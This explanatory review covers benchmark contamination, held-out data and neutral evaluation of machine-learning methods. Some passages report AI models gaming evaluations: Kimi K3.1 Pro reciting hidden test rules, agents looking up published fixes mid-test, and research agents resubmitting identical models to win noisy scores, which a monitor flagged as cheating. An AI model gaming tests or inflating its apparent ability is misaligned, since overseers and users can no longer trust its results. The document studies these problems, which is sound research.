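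Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the result depends heavily on the wording. They used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on problems from papers after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill them in, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one collection of papers. Rewording the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which earlier work had found a clear drop, also removed the drop. A model can therefore show no drop even if it has read the source of a question, either because rewording makes the text hard to recognise or because remembering a paper does not help much with a multi-step problem.

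Another approach hides one of the answer options and asks the model to supply it. An invented wrong answer is hard to reproduce for a model that hasn't seen it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three reproduced the hidden option much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly written problems. They sometimes succeeded on the new problems too, probably because the options followed a pattern, so a few correct guesses don't prove contamination.

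### Practice on the same type of task

A model can improve on a test by training on many similar questions, even if it never sees the test's own. Researchers disagree about whether this is legitimate. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive the evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

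One study tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and split them into models from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as mixing question-and-answer exercises into a model's initial training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 also chose their mix of training text partly by its effect on benchmark scores, which made those benchmarks development data.

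Newer models might also score higher because of larger training budgets. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in initial training, c is the point on the log scale at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

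The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little. Afterwards the two groups' scores differed by about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

As a check, the researchers used only the older models. They copied each of the larger ones, gave the copies some practice, and compared them with the unaltered older models. The practised copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the real newer models had. Giving both groups further practice removed the lead.

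Leaked answers could have produced the same leads, so the researchers also changed the format of the questions. The usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, do not list the options. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Dropping the list from MMLU removed the lead there. A lead that came from memorizing particular questions would not be expected to depend so much on the format, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple-choice tests.

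That skill would carry over to new multiple-choice questions, but people usually read an MMLU score as a measure of knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimate that if all models had practised equally, the best accuracy for a given amount of computing power would have improved only about a sixth as much since November 2023. They compare practice to athletes' altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers never banned altitude training, and everyone could adopt it.

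GSM1k could not have detected this kind of advantage, because a model trained on half a million school arithmetic problems would do equally well on the old set and the new one.

### Access to hidden questions: FrontierMath

Keeping a test off the internet protects it from web crawlers but not from people who have a copy. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25% on it, far more than earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them.

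According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the benchmark but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors.

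According to the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. A participant in another discussion, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, worried that OpenAI could have used the problems as a validation set for a second model that grades steps of reasoning, and then used that model to improve o3. OpenAI also denied this kind of use, saying that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 at all.

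There is no public evidence that the denial is false, but outsiders could not check it. The 50-problem set might have helped, but it did not yet exist in January 2025, as the forum user bruce noted in *bruce's shortform*. Even a finished set of that size would give only a rough check, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about six points. The set could expose a large advantage but not a small one. OpenAI would also have the problem statements and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

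### Familiarity with public code: SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks made from public material are exposed in more ways, because the training data contains both the material itself and discussion of it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each bug, and its fix must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024 and used it to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped using it for that purpose.

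One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

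The two problems make each other worse. When a test checks for a requirement that the bug report doesn't state, a model working only from the report will usually fail, however good its fix is, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. In one such task, from the Django project, the tests required a setting called "edit_only". GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that this setting was added around Django 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, and the best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have had to come from tasks where such knowledge helps.

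OpenAI did not estimate how many points in the models' scores came from memorization. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while it asked the questions, so it could have given hints, although a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also points to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. This justifies some caution, but OpenAI's evidence included its own models, and Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, also rated the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

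OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder cases, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, mostly because of faulty tests or descriptions.

### Hidden rules and altered tasks

Familiarity can extend to a benchmark's grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23.3% of its attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the original rule. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never stated the hidden rules.

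In a replication in the same paper, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and in 1 of 63 for Kimi K3, though some could be good guesses. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the model listed the exact ranges that the tests allowed for the four voices. Textbooks give similar ranges, so this example is less convincing than the one in which the model kept to a rule that the task contradicted.

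Another way to check whether a model already knows the test questions is to change them slightly. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time with the original versions and 68.0% of the time when the requirements or starting code were slightly different. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

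Testing in a different field gives weaker evidence of the same kind. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 matched the strongest models on coding benchmarks but performed like an older model on LatchBio's biology tasks. Kimi K3 may know less biology. But it also kept referring to a "grader" even when there was none, a behavior LatchBio had not noticed in any other model.

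### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can look up a published solution even if it does not remember it. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, examined 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by the model Opus 4.8 Max. According to gmagazine, 63% of the model's successes involved retrieving the existing fix, usually from the public version of the project and sometimes from the change history stored with the code. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) concludes that companies that chose the model for its score had paid for lookup speed rather than reasoning.

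Counting how often an agent copies an answer greatly overstates how much its score depends on copying. If 63% of the successes were lookups, they made up about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14. The agent could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix. A 14-point difference is still more than enough to change a ranking, and for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, the difference was 20.7 points.

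### New methods that contain a language model

Researchers often test a new prompting technique or training recipe by applying it to a public model and measuring the gain. Contamination cancels out of this gain only if the method does not change how the model uses what it has memorized, even though the same model produces both scores.

Suppose a model has seen 400 of a test's 1,000 questions and can solve 60% of questions by reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, it recalls the answers to half of the 400 and reasons about the rest, so it scores 68%. A new prompt happens to resemble the layout of the original test, and the model now recalls 90% of the 400. Its score rises to 74.4%. The developer would report a gain of 6.4 points, but the new prompt would not raise the score on questions the model had never seen.

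Contamination can also hide a real improvement. ERNIE scores 100% on HumanEval, so no method could raise that score, even if it made the model better at programming. A developer can guard against both errors by repeating the comparison on new questions and on several models with different training data. A gain that appears only on a model that can recite the test probably comes from recall.

AI agents that do research may have read the published solution to the problem they are working on. For example, an agent asked to design a better training program for CIFAR-10 might propose a recipe from a well-known paper. The recipe may work as well as its score suggests, but the result is poor evidence that the agent can make discoveries. Earlier tuning on the same test images may also have inflated the score slightly.

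Recall is a less likely explanation when an agent does far better than the published methods, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. The agents could not have reached their best result by remembering the four existing methods, although they may have borrowed ideas from other papers.

Remembered grading rules could also distort an agent's scientific judgement. In one Terminal-Bench task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to correct a measurement of radioactivity in food. It considered an additional correction on physical grounds, but decided against it because of an instruction that was not in the task. The hidden test accepted the answer, so a researcher who saw only the score would have concluded that the reasoning was sound.

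### If every model has seen the test

Some people argue that contaminated benchmarks still rank models fairly because every model was trained on the same web data. This is partly true. Suppose two models can solve 80% and 60% of new questions, and both have memorized the answers to 40% of the test. They will score 88% and 76%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

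The defence fails when models have memorised different amounts. If the weaker model has memorised 80% of the answers and the stronger one none, the weaker model scores 92% and the stronger one 80%. The leaks of 0.8% and 80.1% on GSM8K show that differences this large occur. The public web may not affect all models alike, because developers filter it differently and add their own data. Even if all models had seen the same questions, their scores would still overestimate how well they would do on new ones.

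Giving every model the same practice is a reasonable solution when some models have practised a type of task more than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could do this because a model can practise without seeing the test. Equalising contamination in the same way would mean giving every model all the answers, and the test would then measure little except memory.

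## Held-out data and what it can test

Held-out data had no influence on a method's design, either directly or through scores. Questions written after a model's training ended are one example, because the model can't have memorised them. How much held-out data differ from the development data determines which part of the inflation they can reveal. The table lists the forms of held-out data roughly from weakest to strongest.

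| Held-out data | What is new | Inflation it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A random split | The items | R − S |
| Nested cross-validation | The items, in each round | R − S, from automatic tuning |
| A split by group | The patients, hospitals or websites | R − S, plus tailoring to particular groups |
| A new sample collected the same way | Items that nobody could have used during development | R − S, including contamination and a whole field's reuse of the old test |
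| Later data | The items and the period | The same, plus tailoring to conditions that have since changed |
| Another dataset | The source, and usually the people who collected and labelled it | R − S, plus tailoring to the dataset |
| Another domain or task | The kind of problem | R − S, plus tailoring to the kind of problem |

The developer estimates the inflation by comparing the development score with the held-out score. In the earlier example of a method with nine points of inflation, a random split would reveal two points, and a sample from the target population would reveal all nine. But stronger forms of held-out data also differ more in difficulty from the development data, so a drop in score is harder to interpret.

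A random split can still mislead if the developer splits the wrong unit. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recordings from 30 people. If a developer splits the stretches at random, most people will have some in training and some in testing, and the model can score well by recognising individuals. For a claim about new people, the dataset has 30 independent cases, not 600, and each person's recordings must all fall on one side of the split. Repeating the faulty split many times gives a stable score that still doesn't measure performance on new people. Splitting by hospital is stricter still, and gives a modest test of transfer to new hospitals from a single dataset.

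A new sample collected the same way as a famous dataset has an advantage over a random split of that dataset, because researchers can't have spent years fitting their methods to it using published scores. The new test sets for ImageNet and GSM8K were such samples. But nobody can repeat an old collection exactly, as the mismatch in image quality between the old and new ImageNet test sets showed.

Later data are often easier to get, since new patients will arrive next year anyway. These data also test whether a method still works when conditions change.

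### Nested cross-validation

A researcher with only 40 patients can hardly spare any for a separate test set. Nested cross-validation lets the researcher test on every patient. The researcher divides the patients into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn, using only the other four for tuning.

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, cross-validate every candidate setting, pick the best one, and retrain with it on all four.
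3. Score the resulting model on the part that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, and average the five scores.

Step 2 is the inner loop, which chooses the settings, and the repetition in step 4 is the outer loop, which estimates performance. The five rounds may well choose different settings, so the average describes the whole tuning and training procedure, not any one model. This makes the average suitable for a claim about a method. To get a model for use, the researcher runs step 2 once more on all the data.

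The procedure takes a lot of computation. Baygin and colleagues count K(km + 1) training runs for K outer parts, k inner parts and m candidate settings. Five outer parts, five inner parts and 30 settings require 5 × 151 = 755 runs, compared with 150 for ordinary cross-validation of the same settings.

According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014), the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure, but Varma and Simon showed how large the bias can be without it. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) extended their test on pure noise to samples of different sizes. Nested cross-validation and a simple split both gave chance-level results at every size. Only procedures that pooled training and test data gave overly optimistic results.

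A researcher who only wants to choose an algorithm may not need the extra runs that nested cross-validation requires. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compared 12 algorithms on 115 real datasets. Although its scores were biased, ordinary cross-validation generally led to an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation picked, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune. A researcher who publishes the score as a forecast still needs the outer loop.

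Nested cross-validation protects only against leakage from choices made inside the loop. A developer who sees the nested score, changes the network and runs everything again is using the outer parts as validation data, much as the coding agent did in the search that fitted six models. In principle, researchers could put an AI agent inside the loop, since an agent can start each round with no memory of the others, but they would have to pay for the whole search in every round. For the April weak-to-strong study, five rounds would have cost about $90,000 instead of $18,000.

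### Matching the held-out data to the claim

How different the held-out data should be depends on what the developer claims. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an AI agent is supposed to be, the more its benchmark's held-out set should differ from the data available during development. They sorted 17 benchmarks by the level of generality each seemed to aim for and checked whether each held out the right kind of data for that level.

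| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as American school mathematics | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may be redesigned | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
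| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only five of the 17 benchmarks had suitable held-out data or a stated plan to add it. Seven had neither held-out data nor such a plan. The classification is partly guesswork, because many developers had not made clear how general they meant their benchmarks to be.

One of their cases is WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent, STeP, succeeded on 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice as many as the best agent in WebArena's original paper. STeP's developers had written instructions for particular tasks. To reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. This would fail if the site changed its addresses, or on a site the developers had never seen. Exposing the problem would have required tasks on a seventh site, not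 just more tasks on the same six.

STeP's developers wanted to handle a fixed set of known tasks, and the design makes sense for that purpose. The score is misleading only as a prediction of performance on the web in general. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because removing them from one benchmark is much easier than checking every agent for them.

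It also matters whether the agent may adapt to the new setting before the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes moving an agent to a new environment with no further training from giving it a few demonstrations there first. A trained model that is said to work anywhere should pass the stricter test, with no further training, while a method that builds models should be allowed to build a new one. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), which tested AI agents that design models for monitoring machines, makes the same distinction. Tuning a model on the data used to judge it is overfitting, but building a separate model for each machine is not. The agents recognised most of the datasets from their documentation alone, so a public dataset may not be new to an agent even if its developer has never used it.

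### Ten alignment failures, each with a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) combined several forms of held-out data. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small public models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

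For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed, as a percentage. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages, so a method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps scored zero, although the ordinary average is 53%. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising and how the untrained model had scored, but they never saw a test question. They submitted trained models, and a separate program returned the scores. Methods that clearly damaged general ability, as measured by three further tests, were disqualified.

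For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden, and required it to test the same underlying behaviour in a different setting. For power seeking, they used unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were optimising, which is close to a split by group. For hallucination, they used another dataset on the accuracy of summaries. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is reading, they also changed the format and tested models that used tools.

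The hidden files were stored under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. But most of the hidden benchmarks are public, and the agents worked from a survey of the literature, so they may have known about these benchmarks from published papers. Another program checked each method's code for benchmark data, which would catch copying but not general familiarity with the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

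#### The results

On the visible benchmarks, the best methods closed part of the gap for every failure, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured). On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. If the training had no effect, that result would occur in only about one in a thousand studies. The gains persisted on the larger models, and the audits found better behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

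So at least part of each visible gain carried over to new settings, but how much is less clear. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking. On prompt injection, the untrained model's rating was 8.7, where lower is safer. A method in the middle of the ranking reduced it to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the noise. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top may therefore have improved the benchmark scores more than the behaviour. But the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach, and four methods per failure are too few to tell.

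#### How the hidden benchmark became a validation set

For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues took the three leading methods on the visible benchmarks and chose the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark. They state that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. Suppose each of the three methods had a true accuracy of 80% and was tested on 200 hidden questions. Each score would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest score would overstate the chosen method's true accuracy by about 2.4 points on average.

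This bias doesn't affect the claim that the methods beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks, because that claim concerns the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks. It doesn't affect the Petri audits either, since nobody used them to choose a method. The test on larger models is a little less independent because it used the same hidden benchmark, so a method that suited those particular questions could benefit again.

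In a later experiment, an agent used Petri audit scores to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% is not a held-out result because the agent used the audit as development data.

#### The best of about 150 methods

The winning score on the visible benchmarks is also too high, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high, or 7.5 points on a single 200-question benchmark at 80% accuracy. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the methods differed widely in quality and each score combined several benchmarks.

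Chen and colleagues mention this bias when they compare the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, but the agents' many chances to revise could explain some of it. On sycophancy, the results were 12% and 26%, a smaller difference that luck could more plausibly explain.

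Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. A hidden benchmark helps against this because luck on the visible questions doesn't carry over to the hidden ones.

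#### What happened with only one visible benchmark

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, so they had one team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark and then tested the winning method on three others.

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
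| InjecAgent (the usual hidden benchmark) | 69.4% |

The method worked almost as well on InjecAgent, one of three unseen benchmarks, as on the benchmark it had been fitted to. It did not help on the other two, and it made results worse on one of them. If Chen and colleagues had tested only on InjecAgent, their usual held-out benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalised.

That experiment used a single team, so they repeated it on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three optimised benchmarks. When they tested each team's winner on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For each winner, results improved on one held-out benchmark and got worse on the other two. Testing on only one of the three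 could therefore have shown either an improvement or a decline, depending on the benchmark chosen.

### How held-out data is used up

Held-out data no longer count as held out once a score on them changes a later decision. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) gives an example. The researchers developed a model for agents that act in physical surroundings. It beat the best existing models in a set of environments absent from its training data, but did worse than them in a second set of unseen environments, reserved for the final test. The researchers suspect that their settings and design choices had come to suit the first set.

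They published the failure because they think such results are common but rarely appear in print. After a poor test result, a team will usually keep changing the model until it does well on the test, then write the paper. Readers see only the one good score, on a test set that the team has in effect used for validation.

A program can enforce a single use of the test data more reliably than a person's good intentions can. In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), AI research agents had 100 attempts to improve a machine learning method and saw only validation scores. The software then chose the version with the best validation score and tested it once. Over 18 tasks, the six agents' average test improvement ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 on a common scale, and their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, which is not small relative to the improvements themselves.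 But Zou and colleagues ignored the direction of each difference, so their figure includes cases where the test result was better and can't be read as inflation of the validation scores.

### Guarding access

Organisers of shared benchmarks can't rely on every team to test only once, so they restrict what the teams can see. The simplest measure is to publish the test questions but withhold the answers. This prevents a team from training on the answers, though a determined team could label the questions by hand. It is safer to withhold the questions too and have teams submit a program or a trained model, as the agents did in the alignment study. Either way, teams still learn something about the test from each score.

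A submission limit slows overfitting to the held-out data. At two submissions a week, a team gets about 100 scores a year instead of thousands. But the limit applies to each team, and 50 teams that read one another's papers can still draw on 5,000 scores a year. Organisers can also reveal less in response to each submission, as the Ladder algorithm does.

Kaggle splits a competition's test data into a public part, on which participants can repeatedly score their entries during the competition, and a private part, whose scores are withheld until the end. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts to measure overfitting. The private score is an unbiased estimate for an entry chosen without reference to it, but the winning private score is a little too high because it is the best of many. Both parts come from the same source, so the private score can't reveal whether an entry is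 tailored to that source.

### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

The best-known breach of a submission limit came in the ImageNet contest, which let teams submit to the test server twice a week. On June 2, 2015, the organisers announced on the contest's site that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that period. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

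The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The organisers said that Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' because Baidu could have picked whichever of many very similar models scored best by chance, and could have used test scores to decide which methods to develop further.

Luck alone probably improved Baidu's score only slightly. The test had 100,000 images, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*, so at an error rate near 4.6% the standard error is 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good and independent models would look 0.18 points better than it was, and very similar models would gain much less. With the permitted 48 submissions, the figure is already about 0.15 points, so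 luck from the extra submissions is unlikely to account for the whole 0.22-point lead over Google. This calculation leaves out the organisers' other concern, that test scores had steered the research, because that effect can't be calculated from the number of submissions.

The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu later dismissed the team's leader, who denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless", according to AIwire (2015). The limit worked only if each team used one account, and the organisers took more than five months to notice the breach.

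### The costs of holding data out

The developer can't learn from cases set aside for testing. If half the data go to the test, the tested model has trained on only the other half, and Baygin and colleagues point out that its score may then underestimate the performance of a final model trained on everything, which is the opposite of inflation. The developer can retrain on all the data after the test, but then nobody has tested the exact model that people will use.

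Small held-out sets also give noisy results. The benchmarks in the alignment study had about 200 questions on average, so the 95% interval around a score of 80% runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. A loss of several points on such a test could be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 1,600 questions.

The checks on general ability in the same study show how much this can hide. Each test used 200 or 300 questions, and Chen and colleagues calculate that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed the check. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the reported methods did worse than the untrained models for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten, even though some of the runs started from the same model.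 Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

Ten thousand scans from three hospitals provide only three cases for testing a claim about new hospitals. Developers can rarely find more than a few other datasets for the same purpose, so the strongest forms of held-out data tend to give the least precise results.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks, and a secret benchmark could contain just as many errors for years. Organisers can release a sample of the questions, or publish the whole set once they retire it. Until then, readers have to trust whoever keeps the data. If that is the method's developer, readers have only the developer's word that the data stayed hidden.

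## Evaluation by people who did not develop the method

A developer who holds out test data can still choose weak baselines or leave a disappointing result unpublished. If someone else runs the comparison, the person who benefits from these choices no longer makes them, and readers no longer have to take the developer's word that the test data stayed hidden.

Boulesteix and colleagues call such a comparison neutral if it meets three conditions:

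1. The article is mainly about the comparison and does not introduce a new method.
2. The people who carry it out are reasonably neutral.
3. They choose the methods, datasets and measures in a rational way.

The second condition, neutrality, is the hardest to judge. Boulesteix and colleagues consider someone who published a new method six months ago less neutral than someone who has often used several of the methods as a statistical consultant. Sauer treats neutrality as a matter of degree, because researchers who developed none of the methods may still believe in one of them or distrust another. To meet the third condition, researchers can set rules for what to include, such as every method that at least three applied studies have used.

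Neutral comparisons are common in medicine, where journals publish large trials of existing treatments as well as small early trials of new ones. Boulesteix and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a medical literature with only the early trials. They think the data analysis literature comes close to this, because journal editors often consider well-planned comparisons of existing methods not worth publishing.

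### The same methods in other hands

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021), Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues measured how much difference it makes, in one field, whether a method is evaluated by its own developers or by others. A widely used chip measures methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers have to normalise the raw measurements, or correct them for technical variation, and have proposed dozens of methods for doing so.

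Buchka and colleagues looked for pairs of methods that researchers had compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in a later paper by people who had developed neither. The later paper could introduce a third method. Its developers would want their own method to win but would have no obvious stake in which of the other two did better. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that they might set up both carelessly, so these neutral comparisons are not always good ones.

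The search produced 27 papers and 19 pairs. In a second analysis, Buchka and colleagues counted each test within a paper separately, which raised the number of pairs to 28. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the newer method did better, with ties counted as half.

| | Papers introducing the newer method | Later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
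| Counting separate tests | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

If methods improve over time, newer ones should usually outperform older ones, so a high success rate alone is not evidence of bias. A survey that compared introductory papers on some methods with neutral studies of others could confuse bias with progress. Buchka and colleagues avoided this by following the same pairs of methods in both kinds of paper, since any real advantage of the newer method should appear in both. Progress can therefore explain why the neutral rate is above 50%, but not why the rate in the introductory papers is 30 points higher.

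If the newer method had only a 64.3% chance of winning each introductory comparison, it would win at least 18 of the 19 about 0.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but several share a method or a paper, which is why Buchka and colleagues gave no confidence intervals.

The gap can arise without anyone behaving badly. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get poor results and publish nothing, the ninth gets good results by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it beats its competitors. Both published papers report an improvement. Publication bias affects neutral comparisons less, because researchers can publish them whichever method wins.

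Buchka and colleagues describe their study as illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were introductory and sometimes had to interpret unclear graphs, so their expectations may have widened the gap, though probably not by 30 points. Some methods had also changed between papers or ran as part of a different pipeline. The study recorded only which method performed better, so a reversal could reflect a tiny change in performance, and the results can't be converted into points of accuracy.

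### Swapping two study designs

The survey also can't explain why new methods do worse later. Nießl and colleagues investigated this in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They took two methods for the same task, each from a paper that reported good performance, and tested each with the datasets, competing methods and performance measures from the other's paper. They had developed none of the methods, and because they reused the two papers' evaluation designs, they had little opportunity to favour one method.

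They did this for two tasks: sorting cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data, and finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The team needed papers with working public code, and most of those it considered had none, so it stopped after finding two for each task. Both papers on the second task relied mainly on simulated data. The team first reran the original evaluations. The results did not all match the published numbers exactly, but they supported each paper's conclusion.

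| Method | Task | In its own study design | In the rival's study design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Found subtypes with different survival in 25 of 34 datasets, far ahead of three competitors | Sixth on one survival measure and among the three worst on the other |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | Found survival differences in more datasets than any competitor | Still first, with 16 of 34 datasets |
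| SFMEB | Gene activity | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings |
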